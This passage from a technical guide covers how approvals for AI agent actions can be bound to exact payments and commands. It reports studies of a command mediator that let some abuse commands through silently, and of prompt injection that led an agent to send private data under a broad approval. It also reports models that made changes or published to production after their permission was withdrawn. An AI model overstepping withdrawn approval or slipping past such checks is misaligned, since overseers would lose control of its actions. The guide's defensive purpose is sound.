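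### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law deals with both problems in one rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers payments that customers authorize with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. The process produces an authentication code. Under a requirement called dynamic linking, in the consolidated text of September 2023, the bank or other payment provider has to ensure that:

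1. the payer knows the amount and the payee,
2. the code is specific to that amount and payee,
3. the code it accepts corresponds to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and
4. any change to either one invalidates the code.

The provider also has to protect the information on the payer's screen throughout the process. It may accept each code only once, and nobody should be able to forge a code or derive a new one from an old one.

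The rule requires less than an accounts department needs. It ties the code to the amount and the payee but not to the invoice, so a code for $1,200 to a supplier would also be valid for any other $1,200 bill from that supplier. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and the list of payees. If a manager authorizes $1,200 to one supplier and $3,000 to another, a code that meets only this minimum would still be valid if a program swapped the two amounts.

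A company also can't assume that its bank applies the rule, because the regulation lets providers skip this authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems that the authorities consider at least as secure. The company's own payment service should therefore link each approval to its payment, and it can include more fields than the law requires.

### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, transfers these ideas to agents under the name consent integrity. A system has this property if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

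1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted component outside the agent produces the request from the action itself, and not from anything the agent has written about it.
2. **Faithfulness.** The request includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, or that a command will destroy something for good.
3. **Trusted path.** The agent can't draw on the request, cover it up or answer it.
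4. **Binding.** No other action can run under the approval.

The first two conditions are harder to meet for agents than for signatures. The program that would normally write the explanation is the one the reviewer is supposed to be checking. A reader can also understand a contract as written, but the raw form of an agent's action may be a long shell command that calls a script that downloads another program.

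Weng's design puts a mediator between the agent and the computer. For a shell command, it works like this:

1. A sandbox forces the command through the mediator.
2. The mediator removes padding, undoes any encoding and reads local scripts that the command would run. It also keeps track of where files came from, so it can tell the reviewer that a program was downloaded.
3. If it finds something dangerous, or can't determine what the command does, it writes a request based on its own findings. The agent's explanation may appear beside it, labelled as untrusted. Other commands run without a question.
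4. After an approval, it lets only that exact command run.

No program can work out the effect of every possible command, so Weng also defines a weaker guarantee, relative to the analyser the mediator uses. The analyser doesn't have to explain every action, but it must mark those it can't explain as uninspectable or high-risk instead of presenting them as safe.

### What the prototype caught

Weng tested a prototype on two public collections that other people had written. One is a catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, which gave 1,330 commands. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The last two figures in the first row follow by subtraction:

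| Result | Abuse catalogue | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| flagged for a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| passed silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abuses. For about two thirds of those, it warned only that it couldn't inspect the command, and it gave this warning even more often for normal commands. An "uninspectable" warning therefore gives a reviewer very little information about whether a command is dangerous. A warning about a specific danger is better evidence, since it was over three times as common among the abuses as among normal commands.

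Of the 133 abuses that passed, 85 wrote to scratch directories that the prototype didn't count as outside the project, and 8 were harmless operations such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files that would become dangerous only when a later command used them. The remaining 21 were real gaps, in which an otherwise harmless tool gave access to something more powerful.

Every silent pass involved a program on the prototype's trust list, which contains the tools it may clear without asking. The list also caused most of the false alarms, because 83.4% of the normal commands were uninspectable purely because their tool wasn't on it. Adding tools to the list reduces pointless questions, but each added tool can be abused in its own ways. Silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0% after Weng added checks for writes to sensitive locations and for reading passwords, but a mediator that examines only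 the command and nearby files can't eliminate the trade-off.

The 87.0% probably overstates how often a working developer would be interrupted. The collection covers 6,503 tools, many of which most people never use, while real work involves the same few programs again and again. Weng didn't measure the rate in real use.

The prototype also lacks the trusted path to the reviewer and the sandbox that would force every action through the mediator. The guarantee depends on both, and Weng specifies them and assumes that they work. The prototype does implement the analysis, the request and the check that binds an approval to a command. It refused all three attempts to swap a command after approval, but an agent with another way to run commands could bypass the check.

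Payments are a much easier case. The payment service already holds the only bank credential, so every payment goes through it, and it doesn't have to guess what a transfer does. It can produce the request from the values it is about to send and add facts from the company's own records:

```text
Pay 1,200.00 USD to Northgate Paper
Account 48214471 (on file since March 2023)
Invoice NP-2087
```

If the account isn't in the supplier list, the second line should read "not on file", because an eight-digit number means little to most managers.

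### An approval record for one invoice

The manager's decision now needs a form that the payment service can check. An approval record for this invoice could contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| payee | Northgate Paper |
| account | 48214471 |
| amount | 1200.00 |
| currency | USD |
| invoice | NP-2087 |
| approver | employee 217 |
| approved at | October 5, 2026, 10:15 |
| expires | October 6, 2026, 10:15 |
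| single-use number | a random number, used as the approval's identifier |
| hash | a fingerprint of the first five fields |

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. With a secure function such as SHA-256, changing a single digit of the account gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two payments with the same one. The service can compute it like this:

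```python
def fingerprint(payment):
    exact = {
        "payee": payment.payee,
        "account": payment.account,
        "amount": str(payment.amount),
        "currency": payment.currency,
        "invoice": payment.invoice,
    }
    text = json.dumps(exact, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The program has to write each payment the same way every time. "1200" and "1200.00" are the same amount but have different hashes, so a change of format would make the service refuse a valid payment. The program also has to include the field names, because if it only joined the values together, invoice "12" for amount "300" and invoice "123" for amount "00" would produce the same text.

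This payment has only five short fields, so the service could compare them one by one and get the same result. A hash is more useful when the action is long, such as an email with attachments or a change to thousands of lines of code, or when another system has to check the approval without receiving the content. If the manager approves with a passkey, the service can store the hash next to the challenge it sends, so the signature counts only for this payment.

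The hash doesn't protect the record, because anyone who can edit the record can change the account and compute a new hash. The record therefore belongs in the store that only the code handling the manager's answer can write to. If it has to pass through other systems, the service can sign it.

### Changing the account after approval

The payment service shown earlier accepted an approval number and a payment identifier. Its `redeem` function can now check the payment as well:

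```python
def redeem(approval_id, request):
    with database.transaction():
        record = approvals.lock(approval_id)
        if record is None or not record.approved:
            return False
        if record.hash != fingerprint(request):
            return False
        if record.used_by is None and now() < record.expires:
            record.used_by = request.payment_id
        return record.used_by == request.payment_id
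```

Suppose that after the manager's approval, another node reads an email about "our new bank details" and updates the state. The pay node then sends this request:

| Field | Approved | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| payee | Northgate Paper | Northgate Paper |
| account | 48214471 | **48219035** |
| amount | 1200.00 | 1200.00 |
| currency | USD | USD |
| invoice | NP-2087 | NP-2087 |

The approval is genuine, recent and unused, and four of the five fields match. But the hashes differ, so `redeem` returns false and no money leaves the account. The manager has to see the new account and decide again, whether the email came from a fraudster or the supplier really has changed banks.

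`redeem` compares the payment with the approved one before it marks the approval as used, so a wrong request doesn't use up the approval and the correct payment can still go through. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a simpler system in which a person's approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. Planted text makes the agent send private data first. That email goes out under the approval, and the system then blocks the reply that the person had approved. When the approval covers the exact content, the planted email gets through only if it is identical to the approved reply.

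Agent frameworks often offer both kinds of approval. According to *Human-in-the-loop*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a normal approval applies to one specific tool call. The optional `always_approve` setting stores the reviewer's answer, so the agent may call the same tool for the rest of the run without asking again. If a reviewer used this setting when approving a $1,200 payment to Northgate Paper, the agent could pay any amount to anyone during the rest of that run.

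The expiry time limits how long an approval can go unused, since circumstances may change after it is given. In the code above, it applies only to the first attempt, so a payment first attempted in time can still be retried after a network failure. Once the bank has discarded the idempotency key, however, the payment service should check with the bank what happened to the first attempt before retrying.

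**Values the bank never receives.** Including a field in the hash protects the company only if the bank acts on that field. The earlier `transfer` function sends the account and the amount but no currency, so the manager could approve 1,200 dollars and the bank could send 1,200 pounds even though the hashes match. The function needs to send the currency too.

### Facts that the request only points to

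The payment service must also send the same values it checked. If it computes the hash and then rereads the account from the graph's state, another node can change the account in between, which is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Working from a single copy of the request prevents this error for every value in the request.

A request often also depends on things outside it. If the record contained only "supplier 88" and the service looked up the account when paying, anyone who edited the supplier list after the approval could redirect the money without changing the hash. Similarly, the command "run cleanup.sh" stays the same when someone rewrites the script.

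*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products in which an approval failed to cover what ran. All the flaws have since been fixed. Five involved a change after the approval, such as a rewritten script. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the product had recorded or displayed too little, for instance a program's name without its arguments, and then ran something the approval didn't name. The selection rules exclude several other kinds of approval failure, so the counts don't show how common either problem is. They do suggest that a developer should check what the approval record contains before looking at changes made after approval.

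The record can cover an outside fact in two ways. It can include the fact itself, such as the account number in the invoice record or a hash of the script's content. Or it can give a version, such as "supplier 88, version 7", and the service can refuse the action if the current version is different. The version approach is stricter, since it also refuses the payment when somebody has only corrected the supplier's phone number.

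All of these facts have to come from a single approval. Santos-Grueiro shows how separate checks can add up to a permission that nobody gave. In terms of the invoice graph:

1. The manager approves the invoice while the supplier's entry is at version 7.
2. Someone changes the bank account, which creates version 8.
3. The manager approves the invoice again for version 8, has doubts, and withdraws this second approval.

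The service now checks whether the invoice has a valid approval and finds the one from step 1. It also checks whether an approval names the current version and finds the one from step 3. Both checks pass, but no valid approval covers a payment to the new account. The service has to find one record that passes every check, as `redeem` does by loading a single record.

The last check should also be part of the operation that makes the change. This is simple if the approvals and the data are in one database, because a transaction can cover both. If two separate services hold them, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, which is a short-lived permission for one exact action. The other service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change. The change can still happen up to τ + 2ε after the approval service last checked, where τ is how long the reservation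 lasts and ε is the most that either service's clock can differ from the true time. With a one-minute reservation and clocks accurate to within a second, that is 62 seconds.

In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, the checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took around 50 milliseconds. In paired runs of a LangChain agent, they stopped 28 changes that the framework's own approval path carried out after their permission had lapsed. A service that applies the rule will always refuse such changes, so the result mainly shows that developers can add the checks to an existing framework without modifying it.

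Even a complete approval record covers only the fields its designers thought to include. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found that a signed token covering the user, session, tool, arguments and expiry could not stop side effects that left those fields unchanged.

### When the reviewer edits the payment

If the manager notices that Northgate Paper promised a 15% discount and changes the amount from $1,200 to $1,020, the manager has rejected one payment and proposed another. The old hash correctly doesn't match the new payment.

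The safest procedure is to treat the edit as a new request:

1. The service closes the $1,200 request so that nobody can approve it later.
2. It creates a request for $1,020, with a new number and a new hash.
3. It shows the complete new request to the manager, who approves or rejects it.

The third step takes an extra click, but it catches a typo such as $10,200 before the money is sent. It also lets the service repeat its other checks. A manager who may approve up to $5,000 shouldn't be able to raise a $1,200 request to $50,000. An edit weakens the separation between the person who requests a payment and the person who approves it. If the manager enters a different account, nobody else has looked at it. A lower amount is probably harmless, but a new payee, a new account or a higher amount should go to a second person.

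In LangChain's ready-made approval code, a reviewer who edits a tool call also approves it, and the tool runs immediately with the edited values. Developers can turn off edits for particular tools, which is sensible for payments unless the application adds its own confirmation.

An edit can also lead the model to make an unwanted further call. Its original call was for $1,200, so when the result shows that $1,020 was sent, it may try to "correct" the difference. LangChain therefore advises reviewers to keep their changes small. By default, it also adds a note telling the model that a person replaced the call on purpose and that it should not repeat the original. The model may not follow this instruction. With single-use records, a repeated request for $1,200 has no approval and goes back to the manager.

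### Answers matched to the wrong question

A correct decision can be applied to the wrong payment if several requests are open at once. Suppose the manager approves $3,000 for Harbour Freight and rejects $1,200 for Northgate Paper. If the graph sent the Northgate request first but the manager's screen lists the largest amount first, the program might send back "approve, reject". A system that matches decisions to requests by their order would then pay Northgate and reject the Harbour payment.

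LangGraph matches answers in two ways. Several interrupts inside one node receive their answers strictly in order. Interrupts in parallel branches each have an identifier, and LangChain recommends that a program answering several at once send back a table that pairs every identifier with its answer. If each request includes its invoice number, the program can build the table like this:

```python
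answers = {}
for pending in result["__interrupt__"]:
    invoice = pending.value["invoice"]
    answers[pending.id] = decisions[invoice]
graph.invoke(Command(resume=answers), config)
```

The order on the manager's screen no longer matters, because the program looks up each decision by invoice number.

The ready-made approval code matches answers to actions by order in batched mode and by identifier in per-call mode. LangChain notes that per-call interrupts arrive in no fixed order, so a developer who switches from batched to per-call mode and keeps answering by position will eventually apply an answer to the wrong action.

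The approval record establishes that the payment is still the one in the question, whereas an identifier only connects an answer to a question. The record also limits the damage when answers get swapped, because the application creates it from the request the manager saw, before the graph receives any answer. If a mix-up then sends the graph to pay Northgate, the payment service finds no approval for that payment and refuses. No money goes to the wrong supplier, though Harbour Freight's invoice stays unpaid until someone notices the mistake.

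## Does the recorded decision control what happens next?

Suppose the application has correctly matched and stored the manager's two answers: yes to Harbour Freight (payment A) and no to Northgate Paper (payment B). The program still has to pay A and leave B unpaid.

Refusal safety means that no rejected action takes effect after the rejection. Authorization completeness means that the system carries out every approved action that is still possible and valid within a set limit. A useful test has to measure both, because a program that never pays anyone has perfect refusal safety and one that pays every invoice has perfect completeness. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) scored these two extremes on 100 pairs of cases. Doing nothing prevented all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the approved ones, and doing everything had the opposite result.

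### Approving one payment and rejecting another

The two decisions have four possible outcomes:

| What the bank sends | Refusal safety | Authorization completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A only | yes | yes |
| neither payment | yes | no |
| both payments | no | yes |
| B only | no | no |

Refusal safety still fails if the bank sends payment B and the company gets the money back an hour later, because Deng and colleagues also count effects that someone later reverses. Completeness allows for exceptions. If Harbour Freight has closed its account, nobody can make payment A, so the unpaid invoice doesn't count as a failure.

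Deng and colleagues define the pending work at any time as a difference between two sets. In slightly simpler notation:

pending(t) = approved(t) \ done(t)

Here approved(t) contains the actions that the latest decision authorizes at time t, done(t) contains the actions that have demonstrably happened, and the backslash means "without". Right after the manager answers, approved(t) contains A and done(t) is empty, so A is pending. When the bank confirms the transfer, A enters done(t) and nothing is pending. B is never pending, but the system must keep a record of B's rejection so that no later step pays it.

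If the manager approves payment C on Tuesday and the application treats that answer as replacing Monday's, payment A drops out of the pending set although nobody withdrew it. The application can avoid this by storing the latest decision for each payment separately.

### Changing only the answer

In a paired test, the developer starts two runs from the same data with the same proposed action, approves it in one run and rejects it in the other, and compares the actual effects. The agent's closing message doesn't count as evidence. For the invoice graph, the test could look like this:

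```python
def transfers_after(approve):
    bank = FakeBank()
    graph = build_graph(bank)
    config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": str(uuid4())}}
    graph.invoke({"invoice": large_invoice}, config)
    submit_decision(graph, config, approve)
    return bank.transfers

def test_answer_controls_payment():
    assert transfers_after(approve=True) == [expected_transfer]
    assert transfers_after(approve=False) == []
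```

`submit_decision` should send the answer the same way the manager's form does, so that the test also covers the approval record. The first assertion fails if the graph never pays, and the second fails if it pays regardless of the manager's answer.

Deng and colleagues used paired tests on three layers of agent systems. The model has to request the approved action, the runtime has to resume and run it, and the workflow has to send an approval and a rejection down different paths.

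### Approved work that models left unfinished

In the invoice graph, ordinary code makes the payment after an approval. In many other agents, the decision goes back to the model, which then has to make the right tool calls. Deng and colleagues tested this with the tools of a simulated online shop from τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. Each of three models faced 100 cases, once with an approval and once with a rejection:

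| Model | Approved cases completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In total, the models completed 293 of 300 approved cases and carried out no rejected action. In one of the seven incomplete cases, the model cancelled one item and then asked again about another that the user had already approved. In another case, it confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on the order. One of the seven was arguably good behaviour, because the model had found a price difference and asked for confirmation before continuing.

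A model can comply with a rejection by not making a call, but to finish approved work it has to keep track of what remains, sometimes over many turns. Most of the gaps were in cases with delayed continuations, queues or mixed batches of approvals and rejections.

In a further test, the models respected all 72 rejections despite pressures in the conversation such as urgent shipping or an earlier, broader consent. They still completed the other work that the user had allowed.

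These results don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Deng and colleagues wrote the approval situations themselves, added them to an existing benchmark, and chose cases that seemed likely to cause trouble. Even in cases like these, a model with zero violations in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate of up to 3.7%.

Deng and colleagues then ran 3,300 more approved cases with five versions of the prompt, and 68 remained unfinished. All three models finished all 150 of their runs when the prompt included a list of the approved and completed actions. With the original prompt, GPT-6.1-Sol had finished 142 of 150 runs of the same tasks. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.25), and Deng and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. But such a list is easy to add, and the program can use it to check the model's work.

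### Approved work that runtimes dropped

Far more approved actions failed to run because of the runtimes than because of the models. In the CrewAI framework (version 1.15.37), 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after the program restored a paused workflow.

CrewAI had saved the decisions and the business data correctly, but had lost track of which step should run next. Suppose a payment step waits for two parallel branches, a fraud check and a manager's review, and the fraud check finishes while the review is paused. When the manager approves, both inputs are available and the runtime should start the payment step. CrewAI still had the fraud check's result, but it no longer scheduled the payment step. A similar fault affected approvals behind a router.

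Deng and colleagues restored this bookkeeping in a copy of CrewAI's code, and all 672 approved actions then ran. They changed the handling of joins and routers together, so the result supports the general diagnosis but doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

All 672 rejections held as well, but this is weak evidence that the faulty arrangements respect rejections, because a step that never runs can't violate one. The runs repeated 42 source cases in different arrangements, so the proportion of 336 in 672 depends on how many of those arrangements contained the fault, and doesn't mean that CrewAI drops half of all approvals.

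Google's ADK framework, in version 2.14.0, had a different fault. When the agent proposed two cancellations in parallel and the program approved both in one combined reply, only one ran. This happened with all three models in all three tasks where the agent proposed parallel cancellations. Both ran when the program sent separate replies, either one after another or in parallel.

A combined reply that approved one cancellation and rejected the other also worked, so a developer who tested only the case of payments A and B would have missed the fault. Paired tests for parallel requests should include two approvals as well as one approval and one rejection.

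Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* labels action confirmation experimental and requires each reply to carry the identifier of the request it answers. A combined reply can also work. Mistral AI documents one in which each decision names the tool call it belongs to. But the runtime still has to run every approved call. Deng and colleagues found no lost approvals when they replayed saved proposals in LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

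Both faults occur in specific versions, and a later release may fix them or introduce new ones. The developer should rerun the paired tests after every framework upgrade, with the same database and parallel branches as production.

### Workflows that acted after a rejection

The opposite failure, in which a rejected action is carried out anyway, occurred in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows from connected nodes. From an archive of 5,606 public workflows, Deng and colleagues selected 100 with approval paths they could interpret. They replaced outside services with stand-ins, ran each workflow with an approval and with a rejection, and compared the effects. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, 55 stopped the protected action after a rejection and four carried it out.

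Three of the four never checked the reviewer's decision. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post, regardless of what the reviewer decided. The fourth had a separate branch for rejections, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

All four workflows passed a check that an approval step existed. They would probably also pass a coverage test, because the run went through the approval step before the action. The equivalent mistake in the invoice graph would be an unconditional edge from review to pay_large, so that the manager would see every large invoice but the graph would pay it whatever the manager decided.

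Elastic's *waitForApproval* documents an approval step for automated workflows that finishes "successfully" even when someone declines the request. The workflow then continues unless a later step tests the answer. A developer who assumes that a rejection stops the run, as an error would, could leave out that test.

The four failures are 6.8% of the 59 workflows, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 16.2%. The interval accounts for the small sample but not for how the workflows were selected. Deng and colleagues chose them for their readable approval paths and excluded 41 of the 100, so the true share among all n8n workflows could lie outside the interval. A public workflow may also never have run in a real business. The result still shows that the fault occurs in published workflows and that a paired test can find it.

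Deng and colleagues also provide a tool that searches n8n workflows for human answers that no step checks and for rejection branches that set the status to approved. This is a useful first check, but the developer still needs to run the workflow, because the search could miss an unusual status name or a fault in a later service.

### When a condition changes before execution

An answer can also be correct when the manager gives it and wrong by the time the program acts. Suppose the manager approves $3,000 for Harbour Freight on condition that at least $5,000 remains in the account. Another authorized payment goes out first, so the $3,000 payment would now leave less than $5,000, though the approval hasn't changed.

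Deng and colleagues tested a similar case with simulated banking tools in the Agno framework, version 3.1.12. An approval allowed a transfer only if a reserve remained, and a second payment then used up some of the money. Agno still made the transfer in all four approved runs for each model.

In a second test, the user withdrew one approved transfer and approved another in the message that resumed the run. Agno carried out the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message. It had stored the original confirmation separately from the conversation, so the new text didn't cancel it. In a third test, the agent passed its remaining approved work to a specialist agent:

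| Model | Transfer despite the lost reserve | Withdrawn transfer made | Newly approved transfer omitted | Approved work omitted after delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Each test had 16 runs per model, including controls in which nothing changed. Readers can't use the last two columns to rank the models, because Deng and colleagues had to adapt the procedure for DeepSeek and Claude. The first two columns are the same for every model, which suggests that those faults lie in the framework.

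The program should recheck the approval's conditions immediately before it acts. The approval record therefore needs to state them in a form that code can test, such as `minimum_balance_after: 5000` rather than "fine if we can afford it". The check must also keep two payments from relying on the same money. If two $3,000 payments are each checked against a balance of $10,000, each appears to leave $7,000, but together they leave $4,000, which is below the minimum. To prevent this, the payment service can process the payments one at a time, or set aside the money for the first before checking the second. If other programs can also spend from the account, only the bank can reliably enforce the limit.

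Rechecking too much can block valid work. In a case Santos-Grueiro describes, an approver allowed two changes to the same support ticket at version 7. The first change created version 8, so a rule that tied each approval to the whole ticket blocked the second. This happened with all five models in the study. The system should tie an approval to the facts that matter for the decision and ask for a new approval only when those facts change.

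### Withdrawing an approval

The code that carries out an action has to check whether approval has been withdrawn. Telling the agent helps, but it doesn't replace that check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which permission, or a fact it depended on, changed after the agent had started. The prompt told the models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Without a notice that something had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks with an unauthorized change, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, still made unauthorized changes in 15 tasks, down from 26. In 12 of those 15, it had requested the change before the notice could arrive.

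A tool for looking up the current status worked less consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and completed only two tasks with an unauthorized change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 runs and completed 22 tasks with an unauthorized change. A withdrawal can come after the agent last checks the status, so the payment service has to do its own check in any case.

The `redeem` function shown earlier already refuses a payment whose record is no longer approved. The manager can withdraw an approval through a function that locks the same record:

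```python
def withdraw(approval_id):
    with database.transaction():
        record = approvals.lock(approval_id)
        if record.used_by is not None:
            return "too late"
        record.approved = False
        return "withdrawn"
```

Only one function can hold the lock at a time. If `withdraw` gets it first, the payment service refuses the payment. If `redeem` gets it first, the manager learns that the payment has gone out or is about to, and can contact the bank. The application needs to authenticate the manager for withdrawals too, since anyone who can withdraw approvals can delay the company's payments. If the manager writes "don't pay Harbour Freight after all" in a chat, the application has to call `withdraw` as well as pass the message to the agent.

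As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains, what a withdrawal can prevent depends on how far the action has progressed:

| Progress | Effect of a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| the payment service hasn't accepted the approval | the service refuses the payment |
| the bank has the request but hasn't carried it out | the bank may be able to cancel it |
| the supplier has the money | the company can only ask for it back |

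In the second case, taking away the agent's access to the bank doesn't stop the payment, because the bank already has the request.

Decisions also need version numbers, because messages can arrive out of order. Suppose the manager taps "approve" on a phone with a poor connection, changes their mind, and rejects the payment on a laptop. The rejection arrives first. If the application keeps whichever answer arrives last, the delayed approval replaces the rejection and the payment goes out. To prevent this, each form can submit the version of the decision it displayed along with the manager's answer. The phone and the laptop both displayed version 0, and the rejection creates version 1. When the approval arrives with version 0, the application refuses it and shows the manager the current decision.

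The task can sometimes continue after the payment service refuses. Santos-Grueiro also tested coding agents whose task was to publish a repaired program, and withdrew their permission to publish it to the production system. When nothing checked the permission at publication, three of the models still published to production in all 12 of their runs. With the check, none did, and in 11 of those 12 runs the agent instead published to a test system for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed. In the invoice graph, the agent could save a draft or ask for a new decision.

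### When nobody answers

A manager on holiday may not answer an approval request. LangGraph waits indefinitely by default, so the developer has to decide when the request expires and what happens then.

Products differ in how they handle approval requests that nobody answers. Elastic's approval step fails if nobody responds within the time limit, which is 24 hours by default. In Red Hat's *Configure nodes in workflow visualizer*, expired requests count as denied, but requests have no time limit unless someone sets one. Temporal's *Approval Pattern* treats a timeout as a separate result, so the program can distinguish it from a rejection.

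Other settings let the workflow continue without an answer. According to n8n's *Wait*, a developer can set a time limit, after which the workflow resumes automatically. If the next node makes a payment without checking for approval, the timeout has the same effect as a yes. CrewAI's *Flow HITL Management* describes automatic responses and lists approving low-risk requests as one use, but warns developers to enable them only for non-critical reviews.

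An empty answer can cause the same problem. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes a default result that applies when a reviewer presses Enter without typing anything. Most of the examples that set a default use a revision or a rejection, but one uses "approved", and its next step publishes the content.

If nobody answers a request to approve a protected action, the system should treat the action as not approved. If a company is willing to let a payment go out after a day without an answer, it should openly exempt that kind of payment from review and set a spending limit, because otherwise its accounts will show a review that never took place.

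The application should also treat a timeout differently from a rejection. A manager who rejects an invoice has made a decision, while an expired request only shows that nobody answered in time. The application should send an expired request to another authorized reviewer. This matters most when waiting does harm. In Elastic's example, the workflow asks for permission to isolate a computer after a security alert, and a missing answer could leave an infected machine on the network. Such a request should expire within minutes, with a second person on call.

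### A ledger of pending work

The dropped approvals in CrewAI and ADK would be hard for a manager to notice, because the interface has recorded the click on "approve" and no error appears. The company may learn of the problem only when Harbour Freight complains.

A ledger of pending work makes the omission visible. It applies the formula above to every payment, using the latest decision and the bank's confirmation. When Deng and colleagues checked such a ledger against the shop's database in their paired model tests, it had correctly recorded all 418 completed actions and kept the eight missing ones as pending. The test was small and controlled, but the method is simple enough that most errors would come from bad input data.

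For the invoice graph, the ledger needs only a few states:

| State | What the program does |
|---|---|
| waiting for an answer | reminds the reviewer, then asks someone else |
| approved | makes the payment once |
| sent, result unknown | asks the bank before trying again |
| completed | nothing |
| rejected, withdrawn or expired | makes no payment without a new approval |

The third state covers a crash between the transfer and its ledger entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues handle a similar gap by blocking further actions on the same target or requesting a new review. For payments, asking the bank is usually quicker.

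The ledger has to be outside the graph, because a runtime that has lost track of a step can't be relied on to report it. A separate program can look for overdue payments every few minutes:

```python
def overdue(now):
    return [
        entry for entry in ledger.approved()
        if not bank.has_completed(entry.payment_id)
        and now > entry.approved_at + timedelta(hours=4)
    ]
```

The program should alert a person instead of sending the money itself, since the payment may have stopped for a good reason, such as a changed account number. The approval record for an invoice expires after 24 hours, so an alert after four hours leaves 20 hours to find the fault and make the payment without asking the manager again.

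## How often do reviewers notice a dangerous request?

The designs described so far make the software follow the reviewer's decision. If the manager approves a payment to a fraudster, the approval record ties the decision to the fraudster's account, and the payment service sends the money. The review therefore adds safety only if the reviewer rejects dangerous requests. The share of dangerous requests that reviewers reject is the detection rate.

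### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

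The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Blocking commands whenever either the person or the automatic check objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the automatic check alone.

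The gain is small partly because the testers rarely objected to anything. They also blocked a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116, or 5.2%) than of those it caught (137 of 937, or 14.6%). If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too. A designer who adds a second check should measure what the two catch together, because multiplying their separate miss rates can make the combination look safer than it is.

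A tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100% in this experiment. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, so the results cover only one kind of reviewer error, approving a dangerous request.

### How much weight the result can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones, so outsiders can't check whether the commands happened to be easy for the classifier to catch. Auto mode also missed far more in the independent tests described earlier, where the dangers were less obvious.

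The artificial setting could have made the testers do better or worse than reviewers would in real work. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and a developer whose production database is at risk might read more carefully. However, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The command was also clearly dangerous, while a real mistake may look like a sensible next step.

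The experiment gives a fairly precise average, since sampling error alone would put the true rate for such testers between about 12% and 16%. But because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, it can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could deal with the problem by choosing its reviewers well, but in the second, no reviewer would be reliable. Giving each tester several dangerous prompts would help separate the two explanations, although anyone who noticed the first would probably start looking for more.

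Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and a model graded the harm in each session. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These results support the laboratory findings, but users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than average.

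In a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting planted instructions. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

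### Habituation and automation bias

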